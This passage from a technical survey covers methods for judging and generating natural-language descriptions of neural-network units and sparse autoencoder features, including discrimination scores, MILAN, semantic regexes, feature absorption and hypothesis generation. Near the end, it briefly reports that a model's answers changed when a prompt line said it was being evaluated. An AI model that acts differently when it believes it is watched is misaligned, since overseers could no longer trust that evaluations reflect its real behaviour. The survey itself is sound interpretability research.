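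The requirement is therefore separate only for features that respond to the same texts but differ in some other way. They may be in different layers, or only one may make plural verbs more likely. To distinguish them, a label must include the feature's location or effects, as some of the experts' labels do ("promotes plural verbs").

### The proposed discrimination score

McCann's main proposal is a score that measures how well a description separates a feature f from its neighbors. The procedure is as follows.

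1. Record which texts activate each feature, and choose the k features whose activating texts overlap most with those of f. The measure of overlap is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate either.
2. For each neighbor g, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
3. Give a language model the description of f and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
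4. Count the share of pairs in which the first text gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbors.

McCann's example settings use eight neighbors and four pairs per neighbor, so each feature requires 32 comparisons. The second step removes texts that activate both features, which solves the problem in EleutherAI's test. Choosing neighbors by the texts that activate them also avoids relying on decoder directions.

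In the "stop" example, a neighbor might be active on "stop" in traffic reports. "The word *stop*" fits both texts in every pair, so the language model can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. With "*stop* after *don't*", the model gets the 60 percent of pairs with "don't" right and guesses on the rest, so the score is 0.8. The correct description and "*stop* in song lyrics" both score 1.

McCann did not run the score on any features, so there is no evidence yet that it works in practice. Step 2 also can't produce any pairs if every text that activates a Dalmatian feature also activates a dog feature, because no text then activates only the Dalmatian feature. Features that differ only in how general they are will often be nested like this, and the level of abstraction matters most for them. One-sided near-miss texts still work here, since a text about a poodle can test the description of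 the Dalmatian feature without a matching text that activates only that feature.

The second proposal is to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. This needs no further language model calls, but it is crude. The score of a "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.95 to 0.009, whether or not the label was accurate. Rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would restore the full score without adding any information.

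### Penalizing generic wording

An older method compares units while generating a description, not only while scoring it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes neurons in image networks. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues noticed that people's descriptions were often accurate but generic. For example, annotators described one neuron as responding to "text" when it responded specifically to text on screens.

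MILAN represents a neuron by E, the parts of 15 images that activate it most strongly. It then looks for the description d that maximizes

log p(d | E) − log p(d).

The score for a description d is the log probability that a person would use d for a neuron's images, minus the log probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary neuron. An image-captioning model estimates the first term, and a small language model estimates the second. Both models were trained on 60,000 descriptions that people had written for 20,000 neurons. Subtracting the second term penalizes descriptions that suit many neurons.

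The same quantity appears in McCann's calculation. If p(d) is the share of features that carry label d, then −log₂ p(d) is 2.84 bits for "plural nouns" and 9.50 bits for a label that appears once. Its average over all 722 features equals the 6.65 bits of information that the labels provide.

By Bayes' rule, p(d | E) = p(E | d)p(d)/p(E), so subtracting log p(d) from log p(d | E) leaves log p(E | d) − log p(E), and log p(E) is the same for every description. MILAN in this form therefore selects the description that makes the images most probable, regardless of the description's prior probability. By the size principle, this favors narrow descriptions.

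The full penalty also discourages ordinary words such as "the", which led to unnatural sentences. Hernandez and colleagues therefore gave it a weight λ and maximized log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2. They applied this formula to 50 candidates that already had a high probability under the captioning model. An example with invented probabilities shows how much weaker the penalty becomes. The last two columns give p(d | E)/p(d)^λ, whose logarithm MILAN maximizes.

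| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Text" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.36 |
| "Text on screens" | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.20 |

The specific description wins easily with the full penalty, but "text" wins again with the weight that Hernandez and colleagues used. At that weight, a phrase that is 50 times rarer in general wins only if the captioning model gives it at least 46 percent of the common phrase's probability for these images.

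"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" compared MILAN with ordinary captioning on four networks that MILAN had not seen in training. It used BERTScore to rate how similar the generated descriptions were in meaning to human ones. Scores rose from 0.34 with captioning to 0.38 with MILAN on the first network, and from 0.31 to 0.37, 0.27 to 0.35 and 0.30 to 0.31 on the others. These gains show closer agreement with people, but the human descriptions were sometimes too generic, so a description that correctly added "on screens" could lose points. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how often MILAN found the right scope. MILAN's penalty on generic descriptions also doesn't solve polysemanticity, since MILAN described only one of the two things that activated a neuron responding to both dog faces and cupcakes.

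### A language with explicit scope

Even a well-chosen phrase can be unclear about what it covers. "Color" might mean the word itself, its grammatical variants, or colors such as red and blue. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-form English with a small formal language, named after the regular expressions programmers use to specify patterns in text. Its three basic forms correspond to these three levels of abstraction, so the explainer has to choose one.

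| Form | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | "Color", "colors", "coloring" and other variants |
| `[:field color:]` | "Red", "blue" and other colors |

Explainers can join these forms in sequence, allow alternatives, make a part optional or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. The correct description of the "stop" feature would be `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`. Leaving out the first part would make the description visibly broader. With the English description "the word *stop* in phrases about not stopping", a reader has to guess which phrases count.

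To see whether the restriction reduced accuracy, Boggust and colleagues described 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B. They compared the formal descriptions with English ones produced by two existing methods, one based on Bills and colleagues and the other on Paulo and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all the descriptions. Overall, the formal descriptions did about as well as the English ones, and often better than those from the method based on Bills and colleagues.

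The evidence for equal accuracy is uneven. Six scores on three sets of SAEs gave 18 comparisons, and statistical tests ruled out a loss of more than 5 percent in five of them: clarity on all three sets, detection on GPT-2, and responsiveness, which is similar to detection, on one Gemma set. Clarity compares a feature's activations on newly written texts with its activations on random ones. The explainers also read different numbers of examples, ten for the formal language and five or twenty for English, so the language was not the only difference. Because the detection and responsiveness tests used random inactive texts, they could barely measure the main advantage of explicit scope, which is that it excludes near-miss texts.

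Boggust and colleagues came closer to testing this advantage in a study with 24 AI experts. Participants read a description of a GPT-2 feature and wrote three phrases that should activate it, plus one near-miss phrase that should not. The researchers subtracted the feature's activation on the near-miss phrase from its highest activation on the other three. A large difference meant the participant had understood where the feature's boundary lay. The formal description did as well as the English one or better on 9 of 12 features. This is a modest result, since two equally good formats would reach 9 or more out of 12 by chance at least 7 percent of the time. The researchers also chose features whose descriptions were accurate in both formats, so the study measured how well people understood accurate descriptions, not how often the explainer wrote them.

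Some errors came from the wording of the English descriptions. One feature was active on "expected to" and its variants, but its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore offered a sentence about the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. The formal description, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, had no such detail. For a feature active on times followed by "p.m.", one reader of the English description thought that any evening time would activate it, while every participant who saw the formal description included "p.m."

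Brevity caused the opposite problem for a feature that responds to days of the week in full sentences. Its formal description was `[:field days of the week:]`, and many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly. The English description mentioned specific events and prompted longer phrases, which activated it more. Another feature responded to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, and its formal description, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly implied that the word "guitarist" would activate it too. Explainers using this syntax must choose between a word and a category, but they can still choose the wrong category.

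A formal language also makes it easier to notice when two features do the same thing. Two features in different layers of Gemma both responded to the word "Advertisement". Their English labels were "the word *Advertisement*" and "advertisement markers", but their formal descriptions were identical. Boggust and colleagues also gave each method different samples of texts that activated the same feature. The formal-language method produced the same description 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent and 0 percent for the two English methods.

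Those last figures complicate McCann's prediction that machine-written labels will collide even more often than human ones. If an explainer seldom words its label for a single feature the same way twice, counting identical labels will reveal few collisions, even among features that respond to the same thing. Finding such features would require comparing what their labels cover.

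## Testing with newly written texts that fit the description

A collection of recorded text may contain no example that would show a description to be wrong. An evaluator who can run the model under study can test the description on new texts instead. A language model reads the description and writes texts that fit it. The evaluator then runs the model under study on these texts, and the share that activate the unit estimates the description's precision. Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured precision this way in their audit of GPT-2 neurons.

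### Why new texts expose broad descriptions

The description covers every text in this test, but it may cover hardly any in a random sample of recorded text. The table adds the new test to the "stop" example, with invented but plausible numbers in the last column.

| Description | Detection score on recorded text | New texts that activate the feature, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 0.998 | 2 |
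| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 10 |
| "Stop" in song lyrics | 1 | 4 |
| Song lyrics | 0.99 | 0 |

A writer given "the word *stop*" will produce sentences about bus stops and stop signs, most of which won't activate the feature. The spurious description "*stop* in song lyrics", which no recorded text contradicts, can fail too, because the writer can invent a lyric in which the singer tells someone to stop. But real lyrics often contain "don't stop", so a writer that imitates them might produce ten lyrics that all activate the feature. The narrow description "*stop* after *don't*" gets a perfect score because the test includes no texts with "won't stop".

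The result also depends on what counts as activating the unit. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an automated explainer for SAE features, requires a new text to reach at least half the activation of the feature's strongest example. This rule favors narrow descriptions. For the feature whose activation is 9 on Dalmatians and 4 on other dogs, a new text about a poodle falls short of the 4.5 threshold, so "dogs" scores badly and "Dalmatians" scores well, although the feature is active on every dog.

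*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) measures clarity without a threshold. Its clarity score is |2A − 1|, where A is the chance that a new text activates the unit more strongly than a random recorded one. In one example, a feature was active on the phrase "under someone's belt", as in "a few wins under her belt", but its description was just "belt". Two scores based on recorded text were high because the description is close to the real trigger, but clarity was low because a writer asked for texts about belts rarely thinks of the idiom.

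### Removing the description from the test

A low score can also come from the feature itself, which may be inactive on some texts of the kind that usually activates it. Even a well-chosen description will then score poorly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left the description out of their test so that a poor one could not lower the score.

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 extracts that activate the feature: the 10 strongest and 5 more sampled with a preference for stronger activations.
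2. Show the extracts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write 10 new texts that keep what the extracts share and vary only where the extracts vary.
3. Run the new texts through the model and record whether the feature is active.
4. Take the share of new texts that activate the feature as its sensitivity.

In early trials, adding an automated description to the writer's prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some descriptions were too general or imprecise.

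The test covered 2,061 features from an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most were active on more than half of the new texts written to fit their descriptions. But of the 1,347 features with detection-style interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of their texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance can't explain this result. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for SAEs of this size, only about 10 of the 1,347 would be expected to be active on half or fewer of their texts.

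This conclusion holds only if the new texts are of the same kind as the old ones. Human raters checked this by comparing 102 texts with extracts that activate a feature, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the extracts, compared with 83 percent of texts that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

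However, raters can only judge what they notice, and if a feature depends on a spelling pattern or on the amount of preceding text, a new text can seem to match the description and still lack the trigger. In about 30 percent of the new texts, at most five tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the feature, and these texts failed to activate it more often. Eight features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, three of them possibly because the new texts began with the key word. Some failures may therefore reflect a condition that a better description could state.

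The tested features are also a selected group. A feature had to have at least 15 activating texts in the 2 million tokens, and at least 90 percent of its extracts had to still activate it after being shortened. These rules removed 51 percent of features from SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 percent from those with a million. The remaining features are fairly common and need little context. Their average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in the smaller SAEs and between 0.85 and 0.87 in the largest. Sensitivity still declined with size when Tian and colleagues changed the cutoff or adjusted for how often features are active, and it declined in all seven SAE designs they compared. The sensitivity of the excluded features is unknown.

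### Absorption and splitting

The best-studied cause of low sensitivity is absorption. For example, a "math" feature may be inactive on texts about algebra because the SAE also has an "algebra" feature. If a writer is asked for texts about math, some of them will be about algebra, and the "math" feature won't activate on those.

A simple example shows how much this lowers the training penalty. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as directions s and t, which have length 1 and are at right angles. On the word "short", the SAE has to rebuild s + t. With a separate feature for each direction, both features have activation 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature instead has the direction (s + t)/√2, it can rebuild s + t by itself with an activation of √2, and the penalty drops to about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, but in the second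 case the "begins with S" feature has to be inactive on "short", since otherwise the SAE would add s twice.

Chanin and colleagues produced the effect in a simulation with four artificial features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "begins with S", the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also traced the missing information in Gemma 2 2B to the "short" feature. This feature is a fifth as closely aligned with the "begins with S" direction as the main S feature, but about five times as active on "short", so it contributes about the same amount. Setting it to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had little effect if they first removed its "begins with S" component.

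Absorption is a partial form of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a general feature with several specific ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "math". One SAE had separate features for uppercase and lowercase L. This kind of splitting does little harm to descriptions, because each feature can still be described accurately. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) found a worse kind in sentences where two names could appear in either order. Its SAEs used far more than two features to represent the order, and these features had no clear interpretation.

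Letting more features be active at once does not solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found that when an SAE allows few active features per token, its first-letter features tend to miss many words that start with their letter. When it allows many, they tend to also be active on words that start with other letters. The description "begins with S" is therefore too broad for a feature in the first kind of SAE and too narrow for one in the second.

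Some apparent absorption may come from assuming the wrong description. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they picked the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5 percent of these features closely matched their letter, and most were broader. For example, the feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent something like "B near the start".

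Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the tokens that activated absorbing features didn't begin with the relevant letter, whereas in the usual account an absorbing feature covers a subset of what the general feature should cover, as "short" is a subset of words beginning with S. They also found that 99.99 percent of absorbing features were not nested with the general feature in either direction, though this figure alone proves little because a single stray token is enough to break nesting. In one SAE, the S feature missed 682 tokens beginning with S, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding". If this is typical, both parts of the explanation "begins with S, except *short*" are wrong, and adding more exceptions won't fix it. The evidence is limited to spelling, though, and Zhang and colleagues chose their features differently from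 Chanin and colleagues, so the two teams may have studied different ones.

### Training SAEs to keep general features

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent absorption by changing how SAEs train. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and rebuilds each list of activations several times, using only the first m features each time. Apart from a small auxiliary term, training minimizes

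Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features and the sum runs over m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A separate rule caps the average number of active features.

They illustrate the benefit with SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". An SAE with 1,000 features also had a "Lily" feature, and its general feature was no longer active on that name. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general feature comes early in the order and "Lily" comes later. The smallest reconstruction uses only the early features, so it would lose the information that Lily is female if the general feature were inactive. The general feature therefore stays active on all the names.

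The next table compares Gemma 2 2B SAEs that average 40 active features per token. The absorption rate is the share of tokens for which a linear classifier identifies the first letter correctly but the SAE's feature for that letter is inactive because of absorption.

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

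This is a large improvement for a small loss in reconstruction, although training took about 50 percent longer. But the first two rows measure only spelling, while the sensitivity test covers whatever a feature responds to. In that test, Matryoshka SAEs got worse with size, as the other designs did. So either absorption continues for concepts other than first letters, or something else also lowers sensitivity.

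Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, propose another cause. Some SAEs let only the k highest-scoring features be active on an input, so a slight change in wording can push a feature below the cutoff. They rephrased texts without changing the meaning and checked whether the same features remained active. For the less common features in SAEs trained on GPT-2, the share that remained active fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. The share hardly changed with the size of the SAE. In one case, a feature that ranked 128th and just made the cutoff dropped to 155th after a paraphrase. An extra training penalty raised the share from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts but made no real difference on Gemma 2 9B.

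Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sensitivity rising slightly as SAEs allowed more active features. The two experiments are hard to compare because Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before testing the SAE, which had been trained to reconstruct single-token activations. Their "rare" features were also active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, while Tian and colleagues accepted features with as few as 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens. A crowded cutoff could plausibly cause failures in this type of SAE, but nobody has measured how many failures on ordinary text it causes.

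### Units with several unrelated meanings

For some units, no single level of abstraction is right. A neuron that is active on both legal clauses and recipes, for example, needs a description that lists both. Testing the description "legal clauses" on newly written texts won't reveal that recipes are missing, because the new legal clauses will all activate the neuron and the description will get a perfect score.

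*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) recorded which sentences in a large data set most strongly activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. These sentences seemed to share one simple concept. With sentences from another data set, the same neuron seemed to represent a different concept, which *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes as entirely unrelated to the first. The 2021 paper therefore recommends testing any description on several data sets.

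A more recent response is to write several descriptions for each unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that takes 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity of meaning, and has a language model describe each group. For one GPT-2 neuron that OpenAI had labeled as possibly having a single meaning, the method produced separate descriptions for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. If a unit has only one meaning, the five descriptions are nearly the same. For one such neuron, almost all mentioned units of time.

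Each score below is the probability that a text newly written from the description activates the unit more strongly than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is chance level. The last row gives the scores of two earlier methods that write one description per unit. The GPT-2 XL score is for the method of Bills and colleagues, and the other three are for Output-Centric, which uses a unit's effect on the model's output.

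| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma 2 SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| One description | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions will usually score higher than a single one, even if all five are wrong. When the GPT-2 XL neurons were paired with descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65 and the average was 0.52. The score of 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, which is still a clear gain. The average PRISM description was about as good as the single description on GPT-2 XL and slightly worse on Llama. PRISM's advantage is that it offers several descriptions of similar quality, but the scores don't measure how much of a unit's activity the five cover together.

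The results for SAE features were weak with both methods. The score of 0.43 is below chance, possibly because the published formula gives no credit for ties, which are common because an SAE feature has zero activation on most texts.

### Is the description or the unit at fault?

If a description fails on new texts, it may need rewriting, or the unit may have gaps that no simple description would predict. Running both kinds of generation test on the same unit helps distinguish these cases.

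| Texts written from the description | Texts written from activating examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly inactive | Mostly active | The description is too broad or spurious |
| Mostly inactive | Mostly inactive | The unit has gaps, or its trigger is a pattern the writer missed |
| Mostly active | Mostly inactive | The description fits only a part of the range where the unit is reliable |
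| Mostly active | Mostly active | Neither test finds a fault, but the description may be too narrow |

To check whether a description is too narrow, an evaluator has to return to recorded text and measure what share of the activating texts the description covers. If it misses many, grouping the missed texts by meaning can show whether the description needs widening or the unit has a second, unrelated meaning. A low purity score in *FADE* can also point to a second meaning, because purity falls when texts without the described concept activate the unit strongly. *FADE* reports low purity for many neurons whose descriptions had high simulation scores.

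Puri and colleagues instead kept the units the same and changed the descriptions. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they compared Neuronpedia's descriptions with those from their own method, MaxAct*.

| SAE size | Clarity, Neuronpedia | Clarity, MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Within each row only the descriptions differ, so Neuronpedia's wording accounts for at least 0.14 of the lost clarity in the smaller SAE and 0.17 in the larger one. The cause of the drop between the rows is less certain. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have finer concepts, which are harder to put into words. The features themselves also seem to become less reliable, since average sensitivity fell as SAE size increased, even though that test used no descriptions.

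When the unit stays inactive on some texts that fit the description, a linear classifier trained on the model's own activations can help explain why. If the classifier correctly classifies "short" as beginning with S while the S feature is inactive, the model's activations contain the information but the S feature doesn't capture it. Chanin and colleagues then looked for another feature that carried the information, and counted a case as absorption only if one feature clearly dominated, so they think their absorption rates are probably underestimates. The method also requires labeled examples of the concept, which are easy to get for first letters and much harder to get for "sarcastic praise".

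The distinction matters to the auditor with a feature labeled "harmful requests". If the feature is reliably active only on requests about weapons, "requests about weapons" is a better label, and the auditor knows that other kinds of harm have to be detected another way. If the feature misses some harmful requests of every kind, with no clear pattern, a new label won't improve detection, and the auditor would need to monitor a group of features or use a classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

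## Generating hypotheses from text and testing them on planted rules

The tests so far start with one unit and the question of what activates it. An auditor may instead start with a behavior, such as a model refusing some prompts and answering others, and want to know what separates the two groups. A language model can read samples from both groups and propose hypotheses, which the auditor then checks on held-out texts. Social scientists use the same methods to compare speeches, reviews and headlines, and much of the evidence on how well the methods work comes from their data.

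### Scoring a difference between two sets

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, call this task D5. A hypothesis in D5 is a phrase that is true or false of a single text, such as "mentions lack of legroom". For two sets of texts, A and B, its validity is

V(h) = (share of A that satisfies h) − (share of B that satisfies h).

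A hypothesis that is true of every text in A and none in B has a validity of 1, and one that is true of the same fraction of texts in each has a validity of 0. Zhong and colleagues asked three crowd workers how certain they were that a hypothesis was true of a text, and used their average rating instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

1. Split each set in half and put one half aside for the final test.
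2. Show GPT-3 a few random texts from the other halves, along with the user's goal, and ask for hypotheses. Repeat with different texts until there are 60.
3. Have a smaller language model judge each hypothesis on the texts in those halves, and drop any whose difference could easily be due to chance (a p-value above 0.001).
4. Have people estimate the validity of selected survivors on the texts put aside.

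The user's goal helps set the right level of abstraction for a hypothesis. For example, a user may want to know how high-scoring and low-scoring essays differ in writing style. The rating guide counts "write in first person" as fully relevant to that goal, but "use the word *I*" as only indirectly relevant, because it is evidence of a style rather than a style itself. Raters found 79 percent of GPT-3's hypotheses fully relevant when it was given the goal, and 52 percent when it was not.

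### Which errors the score can rank

Suppose a model refuses requests for a drug dose and answers everything else. Set A contains 100 prompts it refused, and set B contains 100 it answered, including 40 that ask other medical questions. Every prompt in A happens to mention milligrams, and no prompt in B does.

| Hypothesis about the prompt | True in A | True in B | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about medicine | 100 | 40 | 0.60 |
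| Asks for a child's dose | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Asks for a dose | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions milligrams | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The score ranks the correct hypothesis above the broad and narrow ones but ties it with the correlated one. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't break the tie. An auditor who can run the model could break it by running "How many tablets can I take?" and "How many milligrams are in a gram?"

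The penalty for being too broad depends on set B. If only 2 of the answered prompts were about medicine, "asks about medicine" would score 0.98. Detection scoring has the same weakness because it depends on the same difference between two shares. Near-miss texts help here too, because "asks about medicine" scores zero if the auditor fills B with answered medical prompts.

Looking at the two shares separately also helps. A hypothesis with a validity of 0.5 may cover all of A and half of B, which suggests that it is too broad, or half of A and none of B, which suggests that it is too narrow.

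Real differences are much smaller than those in the table. The five discoveries that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail had validities between 0.08 and 0.16 according to human raters. With 100 texts from each set, a score in this range has a standard error of about 0.05, so a hypothesis with a true validity of 0.16 is hard to distinguish from a slightly broader one at 0.12. The smaller language model scored the same five discoveries higher, at 0.11 to 0.38. It may have applied a looser standard than people did, and it scored the hypotheses on the texts used to select them, which tends to inflate the result.

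The score also can't rank a hypothesis that nobody has proposed. In a collection of descriptions of happy moments, women mentioned children or family more often than men did. Zhong and colleagues point out that women may have mentioned people of all kinds more often. If so, "mentions children or family" is too narrow, and finding that out requires proposing and scoring "mentions people" as well.

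### Learning from the examples that hypotheses get wrong

D5 filters its hypotheses but doesn't use their failures to write better ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that does, HypoGeniC, in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*. HypoGeniC keeps a bank of 3 or 20 hypotheses, which it updates as it works through labeled examples.

1. A language model reads a few examples and writes the first hypotheses.
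2. For each new example, the model predicts the label using each of the top-ranked hypotheses in turn.
3. If enough of those hypotheses give the wrong answer, the example goes into a pool.
4. When the pool contains ten examples, the model writes new hypotheses from them. The bank then keeps the highest-ranked hypotheses, old or new.

The ranking uses a reward,

r = accuracy + α√(log t / n),

where n is the number of examples on which the method has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of examples so far, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term gives newer hypotheses a chance. With α = 0.5 and t = 100, a hypothesis that was right on 70 of 100 examples has a reward of 0.81, while one that was right on 6 of 10 has a reward of 0.94 and ranks higher until the method has tested it more.

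Both kinds of error lower accuracy. "Asks about medicine" is right on 80 percent of the 200 prompts in the example above, and "asks for a child's dose" is right on 75 percent. Prompts that would show what is wrong, such as answered questions about side effects, then go into the pool. But the model writes new hypotheses from the pool instead of editing the old ones, so it might add "questions about side effects get answered" and leave "asks about medicine" unchanged. A reader may then have to combine several hypotheses from the bank to find the right level. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar with hotel reviews, where most hypotheses described only genuine reviews or only fake ones, and good predictions required more than one hypothesis.

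HypoGeniC used 200 training examples per task and was tested on 300 others. With Claude 2.1, it identified fake hotel reviews with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 51 percent for the same model given three labeled examples and no hypotheses. On the task of picking which of two news headlines got more clicks, the accuracies were 61 and 60 percent. The gain on hotel reviews is large, but the gain on headlines is well within the margin of error for 300 examples. All the HypoGeniC figures are also somewhat too high because they are the best over many settings.

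The hypotheses still worked on hotel reviews from other cities and websites. HypoGeniC with Claude 2.1 scored 75 percent on these reviews, while RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained directly on the original reviews, fell from 84 to 73 percent. A plausible reason is that RoBERTa had learned details specific to the original reviews, most of which a general statement in English leaves out. One hypothesis contradicted an earlier study of single words, which had linked "future" to fake reviews. HypoGeniC linked mentions of "past experiences or future travel plans" to genuine ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that "future" may often have come from complaints about never staying at the hotel again. If so, the single word was too broad, because it covered one use that indicates a fake review and another that indicates a genuine one.

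### Choosing features before describing them

A language model can read only a few examples at a time, so its first hypotheses depend on which ones it sees. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, avoid this by doing the statistical analysis first. Their method, HypotheSAEs, turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers with an existing embedding model and trains an SAE on those lists. A lasso regression, which gives most features a weight of zero, then picks the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then describes the chosen features, and each description becomes a hypothesis.

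The level of abstraction of the hypotheses therefore depends largely on the SAE, which is trained without outcome data. Its designer sets the total number of features and how many can be active on one text. If the SAE has a feature for medical questions but none for doses, the regression must use the medical one or combine several others. Lasso also tends to keep only one of two correlated features. If one feature responds to dose requests and another to milligrams, Lasso could easily keep the wrong one.

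Movva and colleagues measure how well a property predicts an outcome by its separation score, S. This is the average outcome for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it, ignoring the sign. They prove that a good description preserves the feature's score:

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(p, q).

Here p is the share of texts that the description doesn't cover, and q is the share on which the feature is inactive. Both are close to 1 for rare features, so δ is roughly 1 minus the lower of precision and recall. For a feature with a separation score of 0.5, a description with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 will score at least about 0.3. This lower limit falls to zero if the recall is only 0.50, the average in the GPT-2 audit by Huang, Geiger and colleagues.

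The separation score also penalizes narrow hypotheses less than validity does. If a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0, a hypothesis that is true of only two prompts, both refused, has a validity of 0.02 but a separation score of 0.51. Ranking by separation alone could therefore fill a list with hypotheses about tiny subgroups.

On three real data sets (headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews), 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the three rival methods. Examples include "mentions being surprised or shocked" for popular headlines and "criticizes tax breaks for the wealthy" for Democratic speakers. HypotheSAEs used less than a tenth of the compute of recent methods based on language models, because one pass through the SAE measures every feature of a text at once. *Position* (2025) cites these results in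 arguing that SAEs are most useful for listing concepts nobody knew to look for, since simpler methods often do as well or better once the concept is known.

### Comparing what models write

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE features to compare the outputs of language models. They passed each response through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 65,000 features were active. They based hypotheses on the features whose frequency differed most between two sets of responses, and another language model checked how often each hypothesis was true. Only the reader needs an SAE, so the method works on models whose internal activations aren't public.

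The first experiment tested whether the method could find known differences. The method compared descriptions of films from different genres, and answers that one model had written in different tones. A language model rated the top five features against the correct answer, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some partial matches were at the wrong level of abstraction. For example, one top feature for responses in an "organized" tone was labeled as transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which is only one way of being organized.

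On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the same programming problems with and without a line telling it that it was being evaluated. With the line, its answers showed "structured thinking" 19 points more often. Nothing else in the prompts differed, so there is little doubt that the line caused the change. It is still unclear whether "structured thinking" is the right description of the change or is too broad.

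Jiang and colleagues also asked language models to find the differences directly, without an SAE. This used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method, and the hypotheses had smaller frequency differences on average. The direct approach tended to produce broad judgments such as "flawed reasoning", while the SAE produced narrower ones such as "asking clarifying questions". Narrow hypotheses are easier to check because two readers are more likely to agree on whether a response asks a question than on whether its reasoning is flawed.

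### When the outcome follows something else

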